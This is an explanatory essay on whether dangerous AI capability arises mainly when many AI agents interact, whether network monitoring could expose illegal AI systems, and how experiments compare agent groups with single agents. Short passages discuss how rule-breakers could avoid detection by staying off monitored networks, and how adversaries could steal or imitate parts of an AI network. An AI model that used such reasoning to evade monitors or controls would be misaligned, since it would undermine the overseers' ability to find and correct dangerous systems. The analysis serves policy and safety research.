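# Does dangerous AI capability arise only when many AI systems interact, and could a network reveal illegal AI designs?

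## The claim and the argument behind it

AI systems increasingly work in groups. One program plans a job, passes parts of it to other programs, and collects the results. It may also interact with programs that belong to someone else. Some researchers think that powerful AI is more likely to come mainly from such interactions than from one very capable system working alone. If they are right, an illegal AI system would stay weak unless it interacted with others, and those interactions would reveal it. Enforcers would not have to search every building for secret machines to find the dangerous ones.

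The argument has four steps:

1. Dangerous capability needs continued interaction with many other systems.
2. A system that avoids interaction therefore stays weak.
3. A system that interacts leaves signs that others can read.
4. So a forbidden system is either weak or found.

If "weak" means "without dangerous capability", step 2 is only step 1 turned round. The weight falls on steps 1 and 3, and on a small gap just before the conclusion, since a sign that others *can* read is not yet a sign that somebody has read, understood and reported. "Avoids interaction" here means having no dealings with systems that other people run. (A system can be cut off in other senses, which matter later.)

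The steps come from different writers. The economist Robin Hanson made an early form of step 2 in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), where he complained that futurists keep imagining small groups and single machines that need nothing from the rest of the world. He criticized, among other things, the idea that a small team might improve its own technology so fast that it overtakes everyone else. He argued that advances in each part of the economy depend on advances in all the others, and that regions that were cut off in the past grew more slowly. He also argued that isolated entities get more capable over time, but connected ones do too and stay far ahead. Hanson granted that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible but doubted that people would choose it.

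*Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, an essay by the novelist David Brin, presents Step 3 more as a proposal than an observation. Brin expects that only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, and he wants them to compete and inform on one another. For that to work, each system must have a fixed identity and an address in the real world, which someone must impose before the signs can be read.

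Another economist, Arnold Kling, conditionally connects the two parts of the claim in *The Problem Posed by Social AI*. He suspects that today's models may have little to gain from talking to each other because they learned from such similar data. But if conversation speeds up their learning as it does ours, he expects that police AIs will have to patrol AI social networks to find criminal AIs, in a race that neither side wins permanently.

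### The basic terms

A **model** is a trained network of numbers, called weights, that produces outputs from inputs, such as an answer from a question or a working program from a description. **Training** sets these weights. A developer feeds the network vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Training a leading model occupies a large number of specialised chips for a long time. Running the finished model takes far less computing power, and anyone with a copy of the weights and a suitable computer can do it.

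Each running copy of a model is an **instance**. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once, all with the same weights but each doing a different job. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergence of superintelligence from AI hiveminds*, the author supposes that OpenAI runs a thousand copies of its model o3 and that each can write a hundred research reports a day. If half of that capacity went to copies that read and answer one another's reports, they would produce 50,000 reports a day with no human customer involved. The figures are guesses, and the author asks readers for better ones.

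An instance on its own only responds. When someone gives it a goal, a memory and **tools** (other software it can operate, such as a web browser or a payment account), it becomes an **agent**, which can act over many steps. Several agents that exchange messages, work or resources form a **multi-agent system**. They may be instances of one model or several, with one owner or many. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a small system that produces a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, a fourth runs code on the figures to find trends, and the coordinator writes up the result.

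A **dangerous capability** is the ability to cause or substantially enable large-scale harm, whether or not anyone uses it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) defines the term similarly and warns that such abilities can arise undetected, and even after a developer has released the system. It also counts access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, because an agent with money can buy what it lacks, including more computing power. On that view, a system's danger depends partly on what it has access to, so the same model would be less dangerous without a wallet.

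### Emergence in the modest sense

Writers who defend step 1 often say that capability "emerges" from a network. Goertzel, who builds decentralised AI himself, remarks in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* that people use the word so much that it always needs explaining. The argument needs only a modest sense of the word, in which a property is emergent if the group has it and no member does.

Ants are a familiar example, which Gharbawi also uses in *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on the way home, and other ants tend to follow the stronger scent. Ants on a short route make more trips in an hour than ants on a long one, so the short route gathers more scent and soon draws most of the ants. The colony finds the shorter path even though no ant has compared the two routes or has a map of them. Someone who knows what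 each ant does and how the scent builds up can explain how this happens.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) applies the same idea to software: interactions among a system's members can make the system behave very purposefully, even when the members are much simpler.

Emergence in this sense is easy to produce. The four agents in the financial report example can together write a report that none of them could write alone, but one agent with all four sets of tools might also manage it. Step 1 depends on whether any single system could do what the group does, and the limits of the group's current members don't settle that. A fair test has to measure the **gain from interaction**, which is how much more a group of agents achieves than one agent, or agents working separately, would achieve with the same amount of computing.

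### Only, mainly, first or also

People who agree that interaction matters disagree about how much, and they often use similar words for quite different claims.

The strongest version of the claim is that great capability arises *only* through interaction. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen took this position in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. He argued that intelligence is rooted in rich sensory and bodily exchange with the outside world, so it cannot grow inside a closed box. In his view, superhuman intelligence can emerge "only in a distributed fashion", as a self-organising network of people, computers and other technology. Even this is slightly weaker than step 1, because it concerns superhuman intelligence, and a system might do large-scale harm well before reaching that level.

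*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that dangerous AI capability arises mainly when many AI systems interact. It calls the picture of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" and predicts that more powerful AI will come from "composing richer social systems". The evidence is largely historical. Language, writing and bureaucracy each made groups more intelligent without improving anyone's brain, and a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not know what the accounting system did for the economy as a whole.

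Tomašev and colleagues propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, "may initially emerge" across a network of agents, none of which has that ability alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. The hypothesis is about which form of AGI arrives first. A single machine with the same abilities may follow, and the paper allows for individual AGI-level systems that would need oversight when they work together.

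The weakest version of the claim is that dangerous capabilities can also arise when AI systems interact, which doesn't rule out other sources of danger. Lewis Hammond and colleagues write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that such capabilities "could arise" when a group overcomes limits that keep its members safe, such as a narrow field of use or the lack of long-term memory. In early 2025 they could point to termite-inspired robots that build large structures with no central direction, but they knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent.

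Suppose a developer builds a forbidden system and keeps it away from everyone else's. If dangerous capability arises only through interaction, the system cannot be dangerous, and the conclusion in step 4 holds as long as step 3 does. If it arises first through interaction and later without it, the conclusion holds only until a date that nobody knows in advance. If interaction is just one way it can arise, isolation gives no protection, since the isolated system may be as dangerous as any other.

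"Mainly" is the interesting case because it sounds close to "only". Suppose that 95 of every 100 dangerous systems need dealings with outsiders, and that monitors catch nine in ten of those. They find about 85 and miss about 15. Better monitoring can reduce the 15 to five at best, because five never appear on the network. The 95 would also fall, because it reflects what developers do when nobody is looking for them, and a developer who knows where the monitors look has every reason to avoid dealing with outsiders. A tendency that holds across AI development as a whole may therefore fail for the people the rules are meant to stop.

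So the safety conclusion needs "only", or something so close that the difference does not matter in practice. Goertzel supplies a way to say how close. His concern is theft: someone copies a piece of a large AI network and turns it to bad ends. He wants the network as a whole to stand well above the level at which a system could cause a catastrophe, while every piece that a thief could extract, with a given budget and a given time, stays below it. The same condition works for step 2. Write θ for the level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous, and C(B, T) for the best that an isolated builder can reach with budget B in time T. Then the argument needs

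C(B, T) < θ

for every budget and span of time that a rule-breaker could plausibly command.

Put this way, the requirement differs from Hanson's claim that isolated systems stay far behind connected ones, because an isolated system might be far behind and still pass θ. The requirement can also hold for a small criminal group but fail for a government, or hold this year but fail once the same computing power costs a tenth as much. Goertzel proposes to make it hold for his own network rather than treating it as a fact of nature. He would split the most valuable part of the reasoning, which chooses the next step, into encrypted shares on many machines. He concedes that a patient adversary could still train an imitation by watching the network's output.

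The argument also works only if "interaction" means the same thing in step 1 as in step 3. Evans and colleagues use the word very broadly. They say that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 get better answers by simulating a debate among several points of view within a single train of thought, and they count that debate as social. The copies of o3 in the LessWrong post would read one another's reports on one company's servers. Both may be real interaction and may add real capability, but neither leaves anything on an outside network that a stranger could notice. Evidence that interaction adds capability therefore supports the four-step argument only when the interaction is with systems that someone else can observe.

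### What the answer decides

Regulators have limited staff and legal powers, which they could direct at the laboratories that train models, the computing hardware, the agents people deploy, or the interactions between agents. Where they should focus depends on how much of step 1 is true.

If a single system can become dangerous by itself, the laboratory and the data centre are the natural places to look, and a developer can test the model before release. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this approach would suit an AGI that arrives as one agent built by one institution. But if a group of agents became generally capable, there might be no clear moment when it happened and no obvious owner to test the group. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for tight, persistent clusters in the interaction graph, which shows agents as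 points and their exchanges as lines. Gharbawi, writing with financial supervisors in mind, also warns that benchmarks for individual agents could miss an ability that belongs to the group. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that benchmarks mostly measure single agents working alone.

A wrong answer in either direction could lead to bad policy. Evans and colleagues worry that picturing AI as a single giant mind leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". But if inspectors move from the laboratories to the network, they could miss a laboratory that develops dangerous AI without the network.

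If Step 1 is true, it also creates a problem for regulators. If dangerous capability comes from interaction, a group of agents may acquire it even though every member is legal and has passed its tests. The "weak or found" argument does not cover this case, because there is no forbidden system to find. A monitor on the network would therefore have to detect both illegal systems and dangerous abilities that legal systems have only in combination. An identity check might expose an illegal system, but it would pass every member of a dangerous group of legal ones.

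## Why general capability might appear in networks first

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how general intelligence could arrive as a network in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before today's agents, when most AI systems still did one job each. His basic unit is the service, a system that completes a defined task, such as translating a document or checking a design, with limited time and resources. Firms would keep adding and combining services, and services could take over more of the work of developing new ones. Drexler expected the whole collection to become superhuman without anyone having to build a single machine that does everything and pursues goals of its own. He didn't claim that such a machine was impossible, but he thought people would have little reason to build one.

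Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's model as a precedent for their patchwork AGI hypothesis, but they replace his services with agents. Unlike a service, which acts only on request, an agent can pursue a goal over many steps and seek help.

### What the patchwork hypothesis claims

Tomašev and colleagues call it "highly plausible" that AGI will appear first in a network of AI agents, and they want people to prepare for this. They give no probability or date. They have in mind a future network whose agents are more closely connected than today's. They don't claim that AGI can appear only in such a network.

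A system can also be dangerous without being general. One that was very good at breaking into computers but bad at everything else could do great harm. So even if the hypothesis is right about AGI, dangerous capability might not need a group.

The argument starts from the unevenness of current models, which can reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents built on these models have different strengths and weaknesses because their developers give them different tools and different **scaffolding**, the software around a model that sets the order of its steps and controls when it calls a tool or checks its work. Scaffolding for legal research, for example, has assumptions about that work built in, which can make the agent worse at other tasks. With enough such agents in a network, one agent may be strong where another is weak.

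Firms have a financial reason to keep using many agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe a leading model as "a one-size-fits-all solution" that is far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. They expect this demand to support many specialised agents. Much of the progress in AI would then consist of better **routers**, programs that decide which agent gets which job. They think a specialised model might still cost slightly less even if the largest models became much cheaper.

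Specialist agents also need shared protocols to find one another and hand over work. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets them hand each other tasks. Without such standards, someone has to build a separate connection for each pairing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of shared protocols may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents' own skills.

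They also expect the timing to depend on transaction costs, the costs of arranging a deal on top of its price. If finding an agent, connecting to it and checking its work takes a lot of effort, firms will use few agents and the network will stay sparse. Similarly, firms that adopted electricity and computers first spent heavily on reorganising themselves, and measured productivity dipped before the large gains came. But if standards bring the cost of connecting close to zero, the network could grow dense faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

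A group of this kind might work like a firm, with a common aim and perhaps a coordinator, or like a market, where agents buy and sell skills and prices combine knowledge that no single trader has. In some ways agents should find it easier than people to work together. They exchange information much faster, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, so the group needs fewer layers of management. The group could also include people. If agents set the goals, run the project and hire a person only for a narrow job such as handling a physical object, Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. They concede that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial. A company whose staff use AI tools can already do whatever people can do.

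### A task with three steps

An invented example shows where the gain comes from and when it disappears. A task has three steps, all of which must succeed. Each of three specialists succeeds at its own step with probability 0.9 and at either of the other two with probability 0.1.

A specialist that attempts the whole task alone has a 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%, chance of finishing it. If each step goes to the right specialist, the group's chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. However, handovers between agents can fail. If each of the two handovers works 95% of the time, the group's chance drops to about 66%.

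| Who does the work | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| One specialist does all three steps | 0.9% |
| Three specialists, each step assigned at random | 4.9% |
| Three specialists, each step assigned to the right one | 73% |
| The same, with two handovers at 95% each | 66% |
| One generalist that succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 | 73% |

This gain comes from interaction. If the three specialists each tried the whole task separately, the chance that at least one would finish would be only 2.7%, and they would do three times as much work as the routed group.

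Most of the gain comes from the routing. The group would reach 4.9% with a router that assigned steps at random, while the same agents would reach 73% with one that assigned steps according to each agent's strengths. Tomašev and colleagues say a network might become a patchwork AGI gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better system for distributing tasks, even if the agents themselves stay the same.

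The last row of the table counts against the hypothesis. A single generalist that succeeds at every step with probability 0.9 also finishes 73% of the time, and it has no handovers to lose work in. To match the group's 66%, it needs only about 0.87 on each step, so it can be slightly worse than every specialist at that specialist's own job and still do as well overall. Longer tasks favour the generalist more. On a ten-step task with success at 0.9 per step, the specialists, who need nine handovers, finish 22% of the time and the generalist 35%.

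The specialists regain their advantage if they keep improving. If each succeeds at its own step 99% of the time, they finish the three-step task 88% of the time even with the handovers, well ahead of a generalist that succeeds at each step 90% of the time. So the hypothesis depends on whether specialists improve faster than generalists, which this example can't settle.

### When one model can do every step

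The recent history of AI gives some reason to expect general models to keep taking over work from specialised ones. Ten years ago, developers usually trained separate systems to translate text, summarise it and judge whether a review was favourable. A single language model can now do all three and write software.

AI models have also become better at long tasks, which Tomašev and colleagues name as a weakness of current agents. They put the time horizon of most models on software work below three hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That figure comes from research published in 2025, and the best models now exceed it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, which makes these measurements, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.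 METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons beyond 16 hours. The measurements mostly concern software, so they don't show that any model is good at everything. But they weaken the argument that long tasks need a team because no single agent can work for long enough.

Defenders of the hypothesis can still argue from cost. Perhaps a general model could do every step, but nobody would pay to use it for the easy ones. The example gives a rough idea of the saving required. If the customer can recognise a failure and try again, the group with handovers needs about 1.52 attempts per success and the generalist about 1.37. To make up for failed handovers, an attempt by the group must cost less than about 90% of what the generalist charges. Today's price differences between large and small models are often far bigger than 10%, so the argument works for plenty of ordinary business.

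Cost explains why networks might do most of the world's AI work, but it doesn't show that general capability would appear in networks first. The patchwork hypothesis needs a network that can do what no single member can. If one member is a general model that everyone else finds too expensive, a single system already had the general capability. Someone who wants a forbidden capability badly enough may be willing to pay the higher price.

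A different objection is that assembled parts may never work as well as a single integrated agent. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, have both made similar arguments against the idea that AI's future lies in tools and services. The objection has force. A developer can train one agent on the final outcome, so that its early steps come to suit its later ones, whereas a specialist trained on a single step hasn't learned to fit the steps around it. Handovers between agents also lose information. In the financial report from the previous section, the agent that reads the company filings may notice an odd footnote but leave it out of its summary, and the agent that runs the calculations then won't know to ask about it. Someone also has to divide the task into parts before the work begins, which is hard when nobody yet knows what the work will involve.

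Developers can train a group of agents together on the final outcome, which removes part of the single agent's advantage. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that a group can get around limits on each member, such as how much text a model can process at once, what data it learned from or which tools it may use. A group can also work on many parts of a problem in parallel. The limit on text is specific to particular models, though, and developers keep raising it. Access to tools is different, because making a model smarter doesn't automatically give it the passwords it needs.

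Even if a network reaches general capability first, its lead could be short. A group of agents that solves a new kind of task can leave a record of every step, and a developer can train the next model on that record. Goertzel conceded that an adversary could imitate his network by watching its output. A network's own operators would have much better material to work from. The first AGI might then be a patchwork of agents, followed soon after by a single model trained on what they did.

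### Human culture and identical copies

Some of the confidence in networks comes from human history. A person born 40,000 years ago had much the same brain as a person born today, but nobody then could make steel or a vaccine. Since then, the stock of knowledge has grown, and so has the number of people adding to it and passing it on. Nobody invents a modern technology from scratch, and most people who use one could not explain how it works. Evans and colleagues draw on this history when they describe intelligence as social. If AI follows the same pattern, a population of agents that teach one another could become far more capable than any one member, even if the underlying models did not improve.

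One weakness of the comparison is that people accumulate knowledge in groups partly because they have to. Each person is born knowing nothing, learns slowly through speech and reading, and dies without passing on most of what they learned. A model starts from a large share of what people have written down, and its owner can copy it in full. In effect, a single trained model already holds much of the culture that people need a whole society to maintain. So although human history is strong evidence that accumulated knowledge matters, it is weaker evidence that a machine needs a society to hold it.

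Culture also produces new knowledge, however. Many agents that try different things and share the results will usually discover more than one agent can. A trained model also lacks knowledge of what happened after its training data ended and of what people never published. It is therefore reasonable to expect networks to lead in discovery. This helps the safety argument much less if a dangerous capability relies on published methods than if it requires something new.

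Human groups also benefit from their members' differences. A chemist and a lawyer notice different things and make different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss one error in ten, together they miss one in a thousand. Three copies that overlook exactly the same errors still miss one in ten. Real copies fall somewhere between these cases, since their answers vary from run to run. Kling makes a milder version of this point, suspecting that today's models have little to teach one another.

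Tomašev and colleagues count copies as an advantage, because instances of one model are less likely to work at cross purposes. This is in tension with a hypothesis that relies on complementary skills, since members that are more alike cooperate more smoothly but have less to offer each other. The two can be reconciled if the copies differ in something other than their weights. One instance may have access to a hospital's records and another to a bank account, or they may have spent months on different projects and kept different notes. Together, such copies can do things that none of them can do alone.

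Whether agents differ in *access* or in *skill* affects what an outsider could see. An agent often has to deal with an outside institution, such as a hospital or a bank, to get the access that makes it useful to other agents. If the agents differ only in skill, a builder with copies of the right specialist models can run the whole patchwork in one building without involving anyone else.

### How experts rank multi-agent risk

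There is little direct evidence of how many researchers find the network-first picture convincing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) comes closest, with a survey of 272 AI experts. The survey used the Delphi method, with three rounds from September to November 2025. Experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and could then change their answers. They judged how severe the harm from each of 24 risks could be over the next five years, rating only the risks they knew about. For multi-agent risks, 109 experts claimed relevant expertise, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks.

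Multi-agent risks were not in the top five for severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They were also outside the top five when Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most.

Multi-agent risks ranked in the middle, but the experts still rated the danger as high. On average, they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The survey defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Only five risks exceeded 10%, and multi-agent risks were not among them, so their figure lies between 5% and 10%. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists in AI risk may be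 more worried than other experts, and that they have no record as accurate forecasters.

The ranking is weaker evidence about the patchwork hypothesis than it seems, because the survey gave experts no obvious place to record a belief that general intelligence would first appear in a network. It defined multi-agent risks as conflict, collusion, failures that spread from one system to another, new security weaknesses and a lack of trust. Some experts may have counted abilities that arise in groups under a separate category, dangerous capabilities, which covered abilities that AI systems develop or gain access to. The experts put the probability of a catastrophe from that category at 21.5% if nobody took new precautions.

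The experts disagreed further in their written comments. One treated dangerous capabilities as emerging when developers scale up AI systems and did not mention networks. Another expected a growing number of narrow agents over the next five years rather than a single superintelligence, and so predicted many smaller harms rather than an all-or-nothing outcome. A third called multi-agent systems "a catalyst of other risks" more than a risk of their own.

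Another comment comes close to the patchwork hypothesis but reverses its order, with capable individual systems coming first and the dangerous network following. The commenter was less worried about a sudden leap by the first AGI than about what would happen once many systems at that level existed and could divide up work and coordinate faster than people could supervise.

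## Experiments on what interaction adds

Experiments can partly answer the question of whether a network of agents outperforms a single system, which expert opinion can't settle. Researchers give one agent and a group the same task and compare the results. A fair comparison is hard because a group usually does more computing, and extra computing improves results even when the agents don't read each other's work.

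### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose that an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. If n copies of it try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 100, the result is 87%. A hundred agents that exchanged messages and succeeded 87% of the time would look far better than one agent that succeeds 2% of the time, even though the messages had contributed nothing.

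Separate attempts help in practice, though less than the formula predicts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model a set of real software faults to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one attempt worked for 56% of the faults, more than the 43% that the best system of the time had fixed in a single attempt. If the model had had the same 15.9% chance with every fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Instead, it could fix some faults easily and others not at all. Repeated attempts help only when each attempt has some chance of success. For example, the Pythia family of small models solved none of a set of competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

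Repeated attempts also require a way to pick out the right answer. Software often comes with tests that do this automatically, but many other tasks have no such tests. On mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But when they used majority vote or a model that scores answers to choose one answer per problem, the same increase in attempts raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

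*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that automatic tests can also pass wrong solutions. Suppose an agent is right 2% of the time, and a test accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The first answer to pass the test is right only 29% of the time, and allowing more attempts doesn't raise that percentage. If researchers gave a group of agents a good test and separate agents a poor one, they would mostly measure the difference between the tests.

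Separate attempts are likely to achieve more in hacking than in weapons design, because a hacker can usually see whether an attempt worked, whereas a new weapon design may need slow and expensive trials.

A fair test therefore gives the same amount of computing and the same way of choosing an answer to the group, the separate attempts and a single agent that thinks for longer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) adds a rule for cases where the amounts of computing can't be exactly equal. Showing that interaction helped requires the group to beat an alternative that used at least as much computing. Showing that it didn't help requires an alternative that used no more computing to do at least as well as the group.

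Reading messages also takes computing. If five agents debate for three rounds, they write 15 answers. In each of the last two rounds, every agent also reads the other four agents' answers, for a total of 40 readings. If each reading takes half as much computing as a separate attempt, the debate uses as much computing as 35 attempts. A study that compares this debate with a vote among five separate agents therefore gives the debate seven times as much computing.

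### Which tasks gain from several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with groups on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some groups, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. In others, a coordinator handed out jobs and checked the results. A third kind of group debated as equals, and a fourth combined a coordinator with discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

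The table shows the share of tasks that each arrangement completed, averaged over the models. Some group figures were calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
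| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Working from a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Financial analysis suits a team because the work divides naturally. To assess a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and another looks at the effects on operations. The Minecraft tasks don't divide like this. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. In the team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked materials that every agent could already see, and another did the crafting, so the agents spent their budget on unnecessary messages.

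The average effect across all tasks and all four kinds of group was a loss of 0.3%. Effects ranged from an 81% gain for coordinated teams in finance to a 70% loss for separate agents in Minecraft.

Even in finance, most of the gain came without interaction. Separate agents that exchanged no messages gained about 20 percentage points over one agent, and coordination added about eight more. The separate agents also had no way to choose among their answers, and with a good selection method they might have come closer to the coordinated team.

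The teams may also have used more computing than the single agents. Kim and colleagues report equal budgets of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. But the coordinated teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and completed only about a third as many tasks per token. These figures are hard to reconcile with the teams and single agents having used the same number of tokens.

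Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to help less when a single agent already did well, with a turning point at a success rate of about 45%. If this holds, interaction will add less on any given task as models improve. The exact threshold is doubtful, however, because the pattern became statistically unreliable once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks, and two of those sets contained just 20 tasks each. Groups also do not always help when a single agent does poorly. A single agent completed only 34% of the command-line tasks, and a team with a coordinator did worse.

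Kim and colleagues used the records of each run to estimate how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused. This measure, which they call "error amplification", was 17.2 for agents working separately and 4.4 for coordinated teams, compared with 1 for a single agent. Final results differed much less: separate agents failed on 63% of tasks overall and a single agent on 53%. A coordinator could catch some mistakes before they reached the final answer. For example, single agents lost track of facts they had already established in between 16% and 25% of cases, but teams with a coordinator did so in only about 8%.

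### How much of the gain is extra computing

Anthropic, which builds such systems, has reported one of the largest gains. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the software behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the search and assigns parts of it to other agents, which work at the same time and report back. With Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 doing the searches, the group scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The group divided up the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

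The single agent did not have the same amount of computing as the group, however. By Anthropic's figures, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The group would therefore use nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

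The 80% and 90.2% figures come from different tests, so they don't show that computing produced 80% of the gain. Token use can explain most of the variation between runs without explaining the same share of the gap between a group and a single agent. The results can't show how much the group would have gained if both had used the same amount of computing.

A single agent can't always make good use of a larger budget, though. Every model has a **context window**, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once, and a long search can fill it. Each agent has its own window, so a group can keep using the budget after a single agent would have run out of room. This is an advantage for the group, but one owner can run all the agents.

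Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used results from nine studies to check how often the published gains from groups of agents hold up under a fairer comparison. Groups beat a single attempt by one agent in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did not beat repeated attempts by one agent. Across all the comparisons with repeated attempts or matched resources, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

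In debate experiments by Choi and colleagues, one of the nine studies, five agents who debated were right more often than a single agent, but less often than if they had simply voted without debating. On average, one attempt by a single agent was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A simple vote among the five agents' opening answers, before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time.

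Six of the nine studies were designed to question claims about multi-agent systems, so the sample isn't representative and the audit can't measure how often groups help in general. It does show that a group outperforming a single attempt is weak evidence that interaction helped.

Tran and Kiela (2026) made one of the most careful comparisons in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, which is also among the nine. They tested models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding an author's birthplace and then the river that runs through it. They compared a single agent with five kinds of group, including debates and teams that divided the question into steps, and gave the single agent and each group the same limit on reasoning tokens.

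The single agent came first or did about as well as the best group at every token limit except the lowest, 100 tokens, which left too little room for useful reasoning. At that limit, single agents averaged 29% and debates 37%. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% and debates 38%. However, these questions favour a single line of reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about work that divides as easily as financial analysis.

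### When messages can help

Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a group produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a document can't reveal more about the answer than the document itself does. A single agent that made perfect use of C would therefore do at least as well as a group that had only M.

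Real models use information imperfectly, overlooking details in the middle of long texts and getting distracted by irrelevant material. Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up when such problems become severe, because agents that each read a small part may miss less. The theorem also doesn't account for how long a model computes. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, a model can often get more out of the same information by computing for longer, and discussion is one way to do this.

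Discussion can make a group worse because agents that were right may change their minds. Let a be the chance that one round of discussion turns a wrong agent right, and b the chance that it turns a right agent wrong. If a and b stay the same from round to round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the share of agents with the right answer moves towards

p* = a / (a + b)

Suppose a is 30% and b is 10%, so that p* is 75%. A group that starts with 60% of its agents right will rise to 66% after one round. But a group that starts at 85% will fall to 81%. Discussion is three times as likely to correct a wrong agent as to mislead a right one, but this group has more than five times as many right agents as wrong ones. In reality, an agent is more likely to change its answer if all the others disagree with it, so a and b won't stay exactly constant.

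A reliable outside check can prevent this loss. If agents can change an answer only when a test confirms the new one, b falls to nearly zero and p* rises towards 100%. Such tests are often available to coding agents, but usually not to agents discussing a question of judgement.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment in which five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated 250 difficult exam questions. The debates got 56.7% right and voting among separate attempts got 58.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. But all five agents settled on the same wrong answer in 16.4% of the debates, compared with 2.4% of the time when they answered separately.

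Communication can help more when agents know different things. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. The clues they all saw pointed to a wrong candidate, and the clues to the right one were spread among them, so they had to share what they knew to find the answer.

They mostly failed to do so. Every agent mentioned all of its private clues in only 6% of cases. The agents that debated chose correctly 18% of the time, compared with 1% for separate agents that used nearly the same number of tokens and 25% expected from guessing. Agents that received irrelevant messages from other questions, instead of the real ones, were right about 25% of the time. The debaters' advantage over separate agents was therefore not evidence that they had learned from one another's clues. One agent that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and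 used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

Larger models might share what they know more reliably. Even so, the test shows why someone who can gather all the information would usually give it to one agent. A group is more useful when outside institutions each hold part of the information and nobody can gather it all.

### Mixed groups and larger groups

The patchwork hypothesis depends on agents having different strengths, but most of these experiments used copies of one model. The few results for mixed groups give the hypothesis little support. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a small Qwen model, their mistakes were less similar, but voting between them improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

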